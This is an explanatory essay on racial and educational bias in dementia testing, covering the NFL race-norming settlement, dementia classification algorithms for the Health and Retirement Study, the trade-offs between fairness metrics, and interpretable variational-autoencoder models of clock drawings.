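Race norms are still in use. The NIH Toolbox, a computerised set of cognitive tests widely used by researchers, has "fully adjusted" scores that account for age, sex, education, race and ethnicity. *Psychometric properties of the NIH Toolbox Cognition Battery composites in older adults* (Thomas, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) describes two alternatives that leave race out: an unadjusted score and one adjusted only for age.

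### The football settlement

The best-known dispute over race norms arose from a National Football League (NFL) settlement worth about $1 billion for retired players with dementia and other brain diseases. Its dementia testing used one scoring system for Black people and another for everyone else, according to the Los Angeles Times (2022). More than 60% of living retirees are Black. Because the system set a lower baseline for Black players, they had to score lower than White players to qualify for an award.

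The practice went unnoticed for several years, until two former players, Kevin Henry and Najeh Davenport, sued in 2020. In October 2021, the league and the players' lawyers agreed to stop using "race norms" and "race demographic estimates" (Good Morning America, *NFL, former players reach agreement to end race-norming in concussion settlement program*). The league would also pay for a panel of experts to develop permanent race-neutral norms, according to The Root. A judge approved the plan in March 2022. Black retirees whose claims had failed could ask for a new score or, in some cases, a new test (Dale, 2022, *Judge approves plan between NFL, players to eliminate racial bias*).

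The first results came later that year. The administrators had rescored the tests of 646 Black men without race norms, and nearly half of the men now qualified, according to the Associated Press report *More Black NFL retirees win dementia cases in rescored tests* (2022). Sixty-one had early to moderate dementia under the new scoring, and their awards averaged more than $600,000. Nearly 250 had milder dementia, which entitled them to up to $35,000 in further testing and treatment.

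These figures show that the outcome for about 300 men depended on which norm was used. They don't show that race norms had affected half of all Black claimants, because the first group had met the other requirements and so had the best chance of success. They also can't show how many of the men had dementia, because the results come from applying a different norm to the same tests.

The Associated Press describes race in the formula as a rough proxy for socioeconomic background and notes that neurologists have long used it, with age and education, to help diagnose dementia. Ken Jenkins, a former player who campaigned against the practice, said it was impossible to believe that anyone was born with less cognitive ability. Using race norms doesn't require that belief, since they record a difference in scores whatever its cause. But a player whose scores had never been lowered by poor schooling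 still had to meet the stricter standard.

I think the purpose of the test matters more here than the statistics.

A doctor can follow up a false positive with more tests, but a missed case in a settlement may cost a sick man hundreds of thousands of dollars. Experts told the Associated Press that the formula was never meant to determine payouts.

A similar dispute over the league's disability and retirement plans is ending the same way. Under a deal proposed in May 2026, the plans would use race-neutral methods to rescore the tests that non-white players have taken since 2012 when seeking benefits for cognitive impairment. Nobody yet knows how many players would benefit. The plans deny wrongdoing and say they told their doctors in June 2021 to stop adjusting for race, according to Bloomberg Law's *NFL Benefit Plans Strike Deal Over Cognitive Test Race-Norming* (2026).

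The choice of norm can affect a former football player's test result more than his football career does. *Demographic and Football-Related Characteristics Associated with Objective Cognitive Performance* (Lempke, Brett and colleagues, 2026) tested 295 former NFL players. On all seven tests, age, race and education each accounted for more of the variation in scores than any measure of head-impact exposure, such as the number of concussions. The study left out players who reported dementia, so it doesn't show that football is harmless.

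Lempke and colleagues also compared the players with men from the general population of the same age, race and education, and the players did worse on five of the seven tests. Matching on race is easier to defend in this kind of study because it helps keep differences in schooling and background from being mistaken for effects of football, and nobody's diagnosis or compensation depends on it.

### Replacing race with what it stands for

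Dropping race from the norms without replacing it would bring back the false positives, which rise from 7% to 31% in the invented example. A better norm would replace race with measures of the experiences it stands in for.

Reading level is the most developed candidate, through the work of Manly's group. A score for reading words aloud would replace race in the regression. The man who went to poor schools would probably read less well, so his predicted score would be lower, while the man who went to good schools would keep a high one. The same adjustment would help a White person who had gone to a poor school.

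For this to work, reading ability has to last while other abilities decline, and there is some support for that. Thomas and colleagues place oral reading among the abilities that depend on education and experience and that ageing and disease affect less. Alosco and colleagues used a word-reading test to estimate the football players' ability before any decline. But if dementia impairs someone's reading, their predicted score will fall along with their actual score, and the norm will hide part of the illness.

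Reading level is also of little use for correcting the scores of people who never learned to read. It is only weakly related to drawing, so a norm based on it would probably work better for a vocabulary test than for a clock drawing.

### Separate cut-offs in a national survey

The Health and Retirement Study (HRS) interviews a representative sample of Americans over 50 every two years. It gives them short cognitive tests but does not diagnose dementia, so researchers use algorithms to estimate who has it. They built many of these algorithms with data from the Aging, Demographics, and Memory Study (ADAMS), in which experts assessed 856 HRS participants in person.

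The Langa–Kabeto–Weir algorithm adds up points for recalling words, subtracting sevens and counting backwards, and classifies anyone who scores 6 or less out of 27 as having dementia. It uses other information when a relative answers for the participant. The Hurd algorithm is a regression that includes age, sex, education, test scores and everyday activities. The Wu algorithm includes race but not education. The table gives the algorithms' sensitivity, followed by their specificity, among 760 people from the first round of ADAMS.

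| Algorithm | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langa–Kabeto–Weir | 72%, 91% | 81%, 61% | 86%, 71% |
| Hurd | 73%, 94% | 87%, 83% | 86%, 89% |
| Wu | 77%, 94% | 74%, 79% | 90%, 68% |

Sensitivity was mostly higher for Black and Hispanic participants, and specificity was always lower. The Langa–Kabeto–Weir algorithm showed a similar pattern by schooling, with a specificity of 70% for people who had not finished high school and 95% for everyone else. In later rounds of ADAMS, which contained only new and usually milder cases, all the algorithms missed far more people, and the racial differences in sensitivity were less consistent.

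Including race in the Wu algorithm did not solve the problem. A model that predicts diagnoses can use race like a norm, lowering a Black person's estimated risk because healthy Black people often score low. But it can also raise the estimate because dementia is more common among Black Americans.

These errors matter even when nobody receives a diagnosis. More false positives among Black and Hispanic people make disparities in dementia look larger than they are. Cantu, Cho and colleagues (2024) say in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Monetary Value of Informal Caregiving* that earlier research overestimated the disparities for this reason.

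In *Development of Algorithmic Dementia Ascertainment for Racial/Ethnic Disparities Research*, Gianattasio, Ciarleglio and Power (2020) tried to build algorithms with similar errors in each group. They required sensitivity and specificity to differ by no more than 5 percentage points between groups, accuracy to be at least 80% in every group, and overall sensitivity and specificity to be at least 75% and 90%, respectively. Six algorithms met these conditions, and they recommended three. In these three, sensitivity differed between groups by at most 3 points and specificity by at most 5. Overall sensitivity was 77% to 83%, and overall specificity was 92% to 94%.

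Each of the three algorithms in the Health and Retirement Study's *Gianattasio-Power Predicted Dementia Probability Scores and Dementia Classifications* calculates a person's probability of dementia and compares it with a cut-off for that person's racial or ethnic group. Lowering a cut-off identifies more people with dementia but also misclassifies more people without it. Separate cut-offs can therefore equalise either sensitivity or specificity across groups, but they can equalise both only if the probabilities separate people with and without dementia about equally well in every group.

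The 3-point figure is uncertain because ADAMS is small. Only 76 of the 760 people in the table were Hispanic, and about 21 of them had dementia, judging from the published rates. Missing one more of those 21 would have lowered the sensitivity by almost 5 points. The newer algorithms also used data from the later rounds, but those added few Hispanic cases. MDedge reports that Manly and colleagues have criticised ADAMS for including too few Black, Hispanic and Native American people to give precise estimates.

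The choice of algorithm still changes the results of research. In *Classification Matters*, Nam, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed HRS participants aged 70 and over for up to ten years, using four algorithms to classify dementia. Black participants developed dementia at 2.69 times the rate of White participants according to the Langa–Weir algorithm, and at 1.81 times the rate according to the Expert model, one of the three that Gianattasio, Ciarleglio and Power recommended. The lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate, because the Expert model found about twice as many new cases as the others, and if many of these were false positives in both groups, they would have pulled the ratio towards 1.

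Researchers now also use these algorithms to check doctors' diagnoses. Gianattasio, Steffan and colleagues (2026) found in *Performance of ICD10 Code-Based Dementia Case Definition* that Medicare records contained a likely dementia diagnosis for only half of the people whom the Expert model classified as having dementia. Several earlier studies found that doctors missed dementia disproportionately often in Black or Hispanic people, but this one did not. The algorithms may explain part of the difference. If an older algorithm wrongly classifies a Black person as having dementia, a doctor who correctly makes no diagnosis will appear to have missed a case.

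### Learning from two datasets

Transfer learning is meant to work around the shortage of good data by training a model on a large, imprecise dataset and then adjusting it on a smaller, better one. *Using Transfer Learning to Improve Algorithmic Dementia Classification* (Leist, Glymour and colleagues, 2024) presented an attempt to do this with HRS data, and *Improving accuracy in the estimation of probable dementia* (Kim, Glymour and colleagues, 2025) gave the full account.

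The large dataset was 6,630 HRS participants, with the Hurd algorithm's classifications as labels. The small one was 2,388 people who had taken the Harmonized Cognitive Assessment Protocol (HCAP), an hour-long set of tests. It included 343 Black and 210 Hispanic participants. The method has two steps:

1. Fit a regression to the large dataset, with a penalty on the size of its coefficients. This gives a starting set of coefficients, β₁.
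2. Fit a regression to the small dataset by choosing the coefficients β that minimise the prediction error plus λ × |β − β₁|, where |β − β₁| is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets.

The penalty in the second step keeps each coefficient at its starting value unless the better data provide strong enough evidence to change it. A larger λ means stronger evidence is needed. This suits small groups because the model doesn't have to learn every coefficient from a few hundred people.

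For Black participants, the AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier algorithm. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the label, fell from 0.061 to 0.049. The improvement for Hispanic participants was smaller, with the AUROC rising from 0.87 to 0.89 and the Brier score falling from 0.056 to 0.052.

The comparison gave the new model an advantage because its training and test data overlapped. Kim and colleagues trained it on random samples drawn with replacement from the HCAP participants and tested it on all of them, so on average about 63% of the people in each test had also been in the training sample. The earlier algorithms were trained on ADAMS, without any HCAP labels.

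The dispute over race norms also applies to those labels, because HCAP classifies people by comparing their scores with the scores expected for their age, sex, education, race and ethnicity. A model whose classifications of Black participants match HCAP's more closely therefore reproduces a race-normed classification, along with any mistakes in the norms.

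## How does a model learn to read little schooling as impairment, and how is the gap measured?

Training adjusts a model so that its answers match the labels as closely as possible. If people with little schooling are labeled "impaired" more often, any sign of little schooling helps the model match the labels, whether or not that sign has anything to do with illness. This can happen in several ways, and more than one can affect the same model.

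### Schooling or race as an input

Some developers give a model both the drawing and facts about the person who drew it. The classifiers in *FaIRClocks* received ten features of the drawing along with age, sex, race, ethnicity, years of education and an index of neighbourhood deprivation.

This is not a mistake in itself. Take the earlier invented example, in which healthy people score 4 on average with little schooling and 5 with much, dementia lowers both averages by 2, and 20% and 10% of the two groups have dementia. Suppose also that scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The odds of dementia for a person with a given score are then

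odds given score and schooling = odds given schooling × P(score | dementia, schooling) / P(score | no dementia, schooling)

For someone with little schooling who scores 3, the odds of dementia are 0.25 × 1, which is a 20% chance. For someone with much schooling and the same score, the odds are 0.11 × 7.4, a 45% chance. A model without access to schooling would give both people a 27% chance. So when the training labels are correct diagnoses, a model can use schooling to adjust how it interprets a score, much as a test norm does.

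A model can learn to read little schooling as impairment when the first factor, the odds of impairment given schooling, is too high. The labels in *FaIRClocks* came from the MMSE and from tests of attention and memory, not from diagnoses, and scores on such tests also depend on schooling. If these tests labelled 60% of the group with little schooling as impaired, the starting odds would be 1.5 instead of 0.25, or six times as high. This may be one reason the study's first classifiers flagged every test taker with eight years of schooling or less.

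### Traces of schooling in the drawing

Leaving schooling out of the inputs doesn't solve the problem. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls this approach "fairness through unawareness" and explains that it fails because other features can reveal the group. Clock drawings contain such features. In studies cited in *FaIRClocks*, people with fewer years of education misplaced more digits and left out the hands more often, and both errors are also signs of impairment.

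How much harm the traces do depends on how clearly they reveal the group. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, call this subgroup separability and express it as

P(label | image) = Σ P(label | image, group) × P(group | image)

where the sum runs over the groups. If an image makes the group obvious, P(group | image) is close to 1 for the right group, and the model can learn a separate rule for each. If the image reveals nothing, everyone gets the same averaged rule.

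Jones and Glocker measured separability by training classifiers to predict the group from medical images. The AUROC ranged from 0.64 for sex in photographs of the retina to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays, where it was 0.95 for race. They then relabelled a quarter of the ill people in one group as healthy and trained new models to detect disease. Where separability was below 0.9, the wrong labels did no significant damage, because the models mostly applied a rule learned from everyone else to the mislabelled group. Where separability was higher, accuracy for that group tended to fall.

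They did not study clock drawings, which probably reveal schooling much less clearly than X-rays reveal sex. A model that uses only the drawing will therefore tend towards the averaged rule. This partly protects against bad labels in one group, but the averaged rule is also wrong for people whose healthy drawings look different. Adding years of education to the inputs makes the group easy to identify again.

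### More "impaired" labels in one group

Models also learn how common a label is in each group, and that rate may really differ between groups. *Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease* gives prevalence estimates for Alzheimer's disease from long-term studies: 10% among White Americans, 14% among Hispanic Americans and 18.6% among Black Americans. In data with these rates, a Black person's odds of disease start at about twice a White person's.

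Clinic data can exaggerate such differences because doctors choose which patients to refer. At the Amsterdam clinic, the odds of dementia were 2.9 times as high for patients with low education as for those with high education. A model trained on that clinic's data and then used for screening in the community would still apply this ratio, even if the real difference outside the clinic were much smaller.

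Whether a model should use a difference in prevalence depends on its cause. The model should keep a difference that reflects real illness. In an example from Jones and Glocker, race and disease are connected in the data only because access to healthcare is unequal. They argue that someone who knows the field has to make this judgement, because the data alone aren't enough.

### Too few examples

To score people with little schooling correctly, a model has to learn that a misplaced digit is weaker evidence of impairment in their drawings than in other people's. Learning this takes examples, which are scarce. Only 36 of the 840 patients with MMSE scores in *FaIRClocks* had eight years of schooling or less, and with 70% of patients used for training, the models would have learned from about 25 of them. Getting all 36 wrong would lower overall accuracy by only 4.3 percentage points, so a model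 can do well on average while failing the whole group. Leist and colleagues likewise attribute differences in how well dementia algorithms work across social and racial groups to uneven sample sizes.

Publicly available data offer limited help. For *Geographic and demographic gaps in publicly available Alzheimer's disease datasets* (2026), Singhal, Lin and colleagues asked five chatbots for datasets and checked the answers by hand, which left 24 datasets, 16 of them mainly from the United States. Twelve had no information on ethnicity. In nine of the other 12, more than 80% of participants were White. The highest share of Black participants was 18.8%, or 287 people. None of the datasets recorded whether participants came from rural or urban areas.

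The chatbots missed several of the more diverse datasets, including one with 1,107 Hispanic and 678 Black participants, so the available data are probably a little more diverse than the review found. Singhal and colleagues also did not collect information on education, so we can't tell from their review how many participants had little schooling. The best-known American cohorts probably include few such people. *Advancing fair and explainable machine learning for neuroimaging dementia pattern classification* (Ho, Charisis and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of just over 16 years of education among healthy participants in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI) and a smaller cohort, similar to the NACC data. Singhal and colleagues cite a review in which 71% of 255 studies that applied AI to brain images had used ADNI.

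Training on equal numbers of people from each group may not remove the gap. Ho and colleagues assembled brain scans from 142 healthy people and 142 people with dementia in each of three groups (White, Black and Hispanic), matched for age and sex. A model trained on all three groups missed dementia more often in Black participants than in White participants, by 16 percentage points. The difference was 15 points when they trained it on White participants alone. Brain scans don't depend on practice with a pencil, so the causes may differ from those in drawings.

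### One cut-off for shifted scores

The last mechanism needs no fault in the model at all. Suppose that lack of practice lowers everyone's score by one standard deviation and dementia lowers it by two. The bell curves for people with little schooling then have the same shape as everyone else's but lie one standard deviation lower. If the cut-off is c, measured from the average of healthy people with much schooling, the false positive rates are

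much schooling: Φ(c)  little schooling: Φ(c + 1)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

| Cut-off | False positive rate, much schooling | False positive rate, little schooling | Ratio | Sensitivity, much schooling | Sensitivity, little schooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 50% | 3.2 | 84% | 98% |
| −1.5 | 7% | 31% | 4.6 | 69% | 93% |
| −2 | 2% | 16% | 7.0 | 50% | 84% |

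The shift multiplies the false positive rate by three to seven. Stricter cut-offs reduce false positives in both groups but increase the ratio between them, because a bell curve thins out quickly towards its end. Comparing only the AUROCs would not reveal this gap, because the AUROC depends only on how well the score separates ill from healthy people within each group. It is 0.92 in both groups, whatever the cut-off.

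A shift of this size is realistic. In Ho and colleagues' NACC data, healthy White participants averaged 29.0 on the MMSE with a standard deviation of 1.3, and healthy Black participants averaged 27.9, which is 0.85 standard deviations lower. In the ADNI data the difference was only about a third of a standard deviation, so the gap depends heavily on whom a study recruits. MMSE scores cluster near the maximum of 30, which makes the bell curve a rough approximation.

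### The fairness measures

The next table shows the results of applying the cut-off of −1 to 1,000 people in each group if the labels are right and dementia is twice as common among those with little schooling.

| | Much schooling | Little schooling |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled impaired | 100 | 200 |
| Labelled impaired and flagged | 84 | 196 |
| Labelled unimpaired | 900 | 800 |
| Labelled unimpaired and flagged | 144 | 400 |
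| All flagged | 228 | 596 |

Researchers have proposed many ways to summarise such a table. *FaIRClocks* used IBM software that includes more than 71 measures of bias, described in *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018). The most common measures are below, with L for little schooling and M for much.

| Measure | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | flag rate(L) / flag rate(M) | 59.6% / 22.8% = 2.6 |
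| Equal opportunity difference | sensitivity(L) − sensitivity(M) | 98% − 84% = 14 points |
| Average odds difference | ½ × [FPR(L) − FPR(M) + sensitivity(L) − sensitivity(M)] | ½ × (34 + 14) = 24 points |

(FPR is the false positive rate.)

Disparate impact is a concept from American employment law. As a rule of thumb, US regulators treat it as a warning sign when an employer hires one group at less than 80% of the rate of another. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) adapted this rule for algorithms. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) objects that the ratio is not the same as the legal concept, which also requires a suitable comparison population and a causal link, and allows a defence.

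For screening, the ratio has a more basic flaw, because equal flag rates would hide real illness when one group is ill more often. In this example, one group has twice the other's rate of illness, so even a perfect test would have a disparate impact (DI) of 2.0. *FaIRClocks* reports the measure as 1 − min(DI, 1/DI), where zero means equal flag rates. On that scale, the imperfect test scores 0.62 and the perfect one 0.50.

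Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues introduced for decisions such as loans, requires equal treatment among people who deserve the good outcome. If a researcher codes "impaired" as the positive label, the requirement becomes equal sensitivity, which ignores false positives. In the table, the group with little schooling has the higher sensitivity, so by this measure the test seems to favour them, even though it wrongly flags them half the time.

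The average odds difference includes both kinds of error, but differences between groups can cancel out. A group with a false positive rate 10 points higher and a sensitivity 10 points lower than another group's is worse off in both respects, yet the average odds difference is zero.

Equalized odds avoids this by requiring both gaps to be zero:

P(flag | label, L) = P(flag | label, M), for each label

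Hardt and colleagues achieve it by giving each group its own cut-off after training. In the example, moving the cut-off for people with little schooling from −1 to −2 gives both groups a false positive rate of 16% and a sensitivity of 84%. If the score separated ill from healthy people better in one group, the method might have to make some decisions at random in that group to make its results as poor as the other group's. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) adds that a disease may be harder to predict in one group, so a gap in performance alone does not show that an algorithm is biased.

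A model is calibrated within groups if, in every group, 30% of the people it gives a 30% risk are impaired, and likewise for other scores. A test that only flags or doesn't flag has two possible scores, so calibration requires its predictive values to match across groups. In the table they nearly do, with 37% of flags correct for people with much schooling and 33% for people with little.

All these measures use only each person's group, label, and score or flag. Hardt and colleagues prove that situations with different causes can produce identical data of this kind. The measures therefore can't show whether a 34-point gap in the false positive rate came from the inputs, the sample or the cut-off, each of which needs a different correction.

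### Why the measures conflict

Separate cut-offs equalise the error rates in the example, but they widen the gap in positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are impaired. With the lower cut-off, the test flags 168 of the 200 impaired people with little schooling and 128 of the 800 unimpaired ones. This raises the positive predictive value for people with little schooling from 33% to 57%, while the value for people with much schooling stays at 37%.

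No choice of cut-offs can avoid this. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that the numbers in any such table obey

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × sensitivity

where p is the share of the group that is impaired and PPV is the positive predictive value. With a PPV of 37% and a sensitivity of 84%, the false positive rate has to be 16% if 10% of the group is impaired and 36% if 20% is. The only ways out are equal rates of impairment, or a test so good (or so useless) that the equation no longer forces the groups apart, such as one with no false positives.

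Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for risk scores. Let x be the average risk that a model gives to unimpaired people and y the average it gives to impaired people. If the model is calibrated, the average risk in the whole group must equal the share who are impaired:

(1 − p)x + py = p

Fairness in error rates would require x and y to be the same in both groups. But if y is 0.6, x has to be 0.04 in a group where 10% are impaired and 0.10 in a group where 20% are. The same x and y satisfy both equations only when x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that meeting all the fairness conditions even approximately requires nearly equal rates of impairment or nearly perfect prediction.

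Both papers responded to a dispute over COMPAS, an American tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to be rated high-risk. The company behind the tool replied that a high rating was about equally likely to be right for both groups. Both findings could be true because the groups had different reoffending rates in the data, 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White ones.

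Test theorists had a similar debate decades earlier. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace it to the years after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, when tests for jobs and colleges came under scrutiny. Anne Cleary called a test biased if its predictions were consistently too high or too low for a group. Thorndike wanted each group to have the same ratio of people selected to people who would succeed. Darlington showed in 1971 that the two definitions agree only if the test predicts perfectly or success is unrelated to the group. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed what is now called equal opportunity, and in 1976 Petersen and Novick considered equalized odds. Research on such definitions then largely stopped, and Cole later wrote that it had produced no generally accepted way of deciding whether a test is fair.

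### Choosing a rule for screening

A screening programme therefore has to choose between using the same cut-off score for everyone, flagging everyone above the same risk of dementia, and equalising the error rates. For the example, the table shows how each rule affects people with little schooling if the cut-off for people with much schooling stays at −1.

| Rule | Cut-off | False positive rate | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
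|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score | −1 | 50% | 98% | 33% |
| Same risk | −1.6 | 28% | 92% | 45% |
| Same error rates | −2 | 16% | 84% | 57% |
| (People with much schooling) | −1 | 16% | 84% | 37% |

The first rule is hard to defend, because it penalises people for lack of practice. The choice between the other two is less obvious. The same-risk rule flags everyone whose risk of dementia is at least 10%, which is the risk for a person with much schooling at the cut-off of −1. Equalising the error rates means flagging people with little schooling only if their risk is at least 20%, so the programme would flag someone with much schooling and a 12% risk but not someone with little schooling and a 15% risk.

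*The ethics of data mining in healthcare* treats the choice of measure as a policy decision that depends on how the test is used, and the example supports this. If a flag leads only to a longer assessment, the same-risk rule seems better because it offers the assessment to everyone with the same need. Protecting healthy people equally matters more if a flag could make someone lose their driving licence or put a wrong diagnosis in their record. The same-risk rule also requires accurate risk estimates for people with little schooling, which a model trained on only about 25 of them is unlikely to produce.

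## What is an interpretable representation of a clock drawing, and how is it learned?

A representation of a clock drawing is a short list of numbers that describes it, and it is interpretable if each number corresponds to something a person can see, such as how oval the clock face is. A network can learn the representation from unlabelled drawings, which are much easier to collect than drawings by people with a careful diagnosis, especially people with little schooling. A classifier then uses the few labelled drawings to learn to predict the diagnosis from these numbers. This usually takes fewer examples than learning to predict it from thousands of pixels.

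### Compressing a drawing and rebuilding it

An autoencoder is a network made of an encoder, which turns an image into a few numbers called latent variables, and a decoder, which approximately rebuilds the image from them. Training adjusts both parts to make the rebuilt images as close to the originals as possible. This takes no labels, because each rebuilt image is compared with its original. An image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 4,096 values, so a network with ten latent variables must reduce these to ten numbers that capture most of the differences between drawings.

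A plain autoencoder can give similar clocks very different codes, and a code that lies between two others may decode into something that isn't a clock. A variational autoencoder (VAE) avoids this. For each drawing x, its encoder gives every latent variable zⱼ a bell curve, with mean mⱼ and standard deviation sⱼ, instead of a single value. The decoder then works from values drawn at random from these curves, so nearby values have to produce similar clocks. Training minimises the average, over all drawings, of

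loss = reconstruction error + Σ KL(q(zⱼ | x) ‖ p(zⱼ))

The reconstruction error measures how much the rebuilt image differs from the original, pixel by pixel. With the usual cross-entropy measure, a pixel that contains ink adds −ln(v) to the error, where v is the decoder's value for that pixel, from 0 (blank) to 1 (ink). A value of 0.9 adds about 0.1, and a value of 0.1 adds about 2.3.

The second term is a penalty for straying from a simple prior. Here q(zⱼ | x) is the encoder's bell curve for this drawing, and the prior p(zⱼ) is a standard bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which is the same for every drawing. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two curves are:

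KL = ½ (m² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

With m = 0 and s = 1 the penalty is zero, but a variable with these values for every drawing gives the decoder no information. With m = 2 and s = 0.5, the variable marks a drawing as unusual, and the penalty is 2.3, about the same as the loss from one badly wrong pixel. The network will use the variable this way only if doing so reduces the pixel loss by more than the penalty. Every pixel counts equally, so the long outline of the face affects the loss more than the details of a digit.

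### What the RF-VAE adds

The VAE loss doesn't require each latent variable to describe a single feature. Changing one variable might change both the size of the clock and the length of its hands. Researchers call such variables entangled, and call a representation disentangled if changing any one variable changes only one aspect of the image.

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Relevance Factor VAE*, introduced the RF-VAE to improve on an earlier model, Factor-VAE. Factor-VAE adds a penalty on total correlation:

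total correlation = KL(q(z) ‖ q(z₁) × q(z₂) × …)

In this formula, q(z) is the distribution of complete codes across all the drawings, and the product is what that distribution would be if the latent variables were independent. The penalty is zero when the variables carry no information about one another. Calculating the penalty directly is hard, so a second network learns to tell the real codes from codes with independent entries. The better this network tells them apart, the larger the penalty.

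The RF-VAE also learns which latent variables matter. Researchers have to choose the number of variables in advance and usually choose too many, which leaves some of them redundant or filled with noise. The RF-VAE gives each variable a relevance rⱼ between 0 and 1 and learns it along with the rest of the network:

loss = reconstruction error + Σ λ(rⱼ) KLⱼ + γ × total correlation + η₁ Σ rⱼ + η₂ Σ H(rⱼ)

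The weight λ falls as relevance rises, for example from 10 at r = 0 to 0.1 at r = 1. The variable with a KL of 2.3 would then add 23 to the loss if it were irrelevant and 0.23 if it were relevant. Training therefore pushes irrelevant variables back to the prior, where they carry no information. They also don't count towards the total correlation. The η₁ term penalizes relevance so that the network doesn't treat every variable as relevant. H is highest at r = 0.5, so minimizing it pushes each relevance towards 0 or 1.

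Kim and colleagues tested the method on artificial images whose true factors they knew. On faces that varied in identity, lighting and two viewing angles, an RF-VAE with ten latent variables found four relevant ones, while three other models used between six and eight. It did worse on images of ovals, squares and hearts, where it found only three of the five factors. Shape comes in distinct kinds, which a continuous variable represents badly. Clock drawings could cause similar problems, because a clock hand is either present or missing. With the ovals alone, the RF-VAE spread rotation over two variables, and on images of teapots, two of the seven variables it identified as relevant had no visible effect.

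### Two numbers for a clock

At the University of Florida, Bandyopadhyay, Dion and colleagues first tried an ordinary variational autoencoder (VAE) with only two latent variables. In *Variational autoencoder provides proof of concept* (2022), they trained it on 13,580 unlabelled clocks drawn by people aged 65 and over during a check-up before surgery. They then trained a classifier and adjusted the encoder using 53 clocks by people with dementia and 60 by people without.

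The model's AUROC was 0.78 on another 18 dementia clocks and 20 non-dementia clocks. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.59 to 0.91, because there were so few drawings. A second test on 41 dementia and 50 non-dementia clocks gave 0.77, but these came from the same pool of participants, so they don't show how the model would do elsewhere.

Two variables were too few to represent the features separately. In one part of the latent space, for example, the tilt of an oval clock face changed together with its size. The reconstructed clocks had no readable digits. The classifier missed people with dementia who drew round clock faces of normal size but left out the hands or made them too short.

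The classifier also flagged some healthy people because the software had cropped their drawings badly and made round clock faces look oval. The researchers found this fault by comparing the misclassified drawings with their positions in the latent space. It would have been harder to find with a less transparent model.

### Ten factors and their names

In *Explainable semi-supervised deep learning*, Bandyopadhyay, Wittmayer and colleagues (2023) trained the next model, an RF-VAE with ten latent variables, on 23,521 clocks from 11,762 people, pooling command and copy clocks.

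The researchers named each of the network's ten latent variables by varying it from −3 to +3 while holding the other nine constant, and looking at the clocks the decoder produced. They called the variable that changed the face from tall to flat "prolate–oblate." They then tested which variables differed between 110 clocks drawn by people with dementia and 220 drawn by people without, after matching the two groups on age and education.

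| Factor | Differed in dementia after matching? |
|---|---|
| Size | Yes, the most |
| Egg or avocado shape | Yes |
| Tall to flat face | Yes |
| Height at which the hands meet | Yes |
| Leaning oval (two factors) | At least one did |
| Angle between the hands | Yes |
| Rotation of both hands together | Yes |
| Square to diamond-shaped face | No |
| Bulge on one side | No |

The typical dementia clock was small, flattened and avocado-shaped, with its hands too far apart and meeting away from the centre. The matching reduced the statistical significance of hand rotation more than that of any other factor, so the link between rotation and dementia may have been partly due to age or schooling.

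The matching probably left a large difference in age. People with dementia were 80 on average and the others 68, with a standard deviation of 6 years in each group. If ages follow a bell curve, choosing the 220 of the 350 non-dementia clocks drawn by the oldest people would still give an average age of about 72. The matching could have closed the gap only by using some of these clocks more than once.

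The group also trained classifiers and tested them on 28 dementia clocks and 87 others.

| Input | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten factors | 0.86 | 90% | 82% |
| Age, sex, race and years of education | 0.81 | 70% | 92% |
| Both | 0.96 | 96% | 95% |

Facts about the person separated the groups almost as well as the drawing did, which isn't surprising because one group was 12 years older and had three fewer years of education (13 compared with 16). The 0.96 therefore gives little indication of how well the model would separate people of the same age and schooling.

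Some of the test participants probably also had a clock in the training set. Each of the 175 people without dementia drew two clocks, and 263 of these 350 clocks were used for training. Since 263 is odd, at least one person had a clock in each set. If the group divided the clocks at random without keeping each person's pair together, many people had their clocks split this way, which would inflate the results.

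In the independent Toronto comparison by Bone and colleagues, the RF-VAE reached a balanced accuracy of only 69.1%, compared with the 86% calculated from the figures for the ten factors alone. Two conventional image networks reached 73.3% and 72.3%, and the vision transformer did best. Differences between the two groups of patients may explain part of the drop from 86%, but not why the RF-VAE came last among methods tested on the same people.

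### How far the names can be trusted

A latent variable's name may describe only part of what the variable does. In the 2023 model, the decoded clocks lost digits towards the extremes of all ten factors. A classifier that seems to rely on a bulging face may therefore be responding partly to missing digits.

Geometry can also link factors. On a round clock, hands pointing at 11 and 2 are 90 degrees apart. If the clock is three-quarters as tall as it is wide, they are 104 degrees apart, although both still point at the right numbers. The latent variables were uncorrelated in the training data, but Bandyopadhyay and colleagues found that flat faces and wide angles went together in the clocks used for classification. Too wide an angle may therefore be another sign of a flat face rather than a separate mistake in telling the time.

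A more basic problem is that unlabelled images can't settle which features the variables should represent. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can guarantee disentangled factors without built-in assumptions about the model and the data. Suppose that a stands for size and b for tilt, and that the two are independent and follow standard bell curves. Now define

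u = (a + b) / √2  v = (a − b) / √2

The variables u and v are also independent and follow standard bell curves. A decoder that reverses the mixing can produce the same clocks from them, but changing u alone changes both size and tilt. The total correlation is zero for both pairs, so penalizing it does not favor a and b over u and v.

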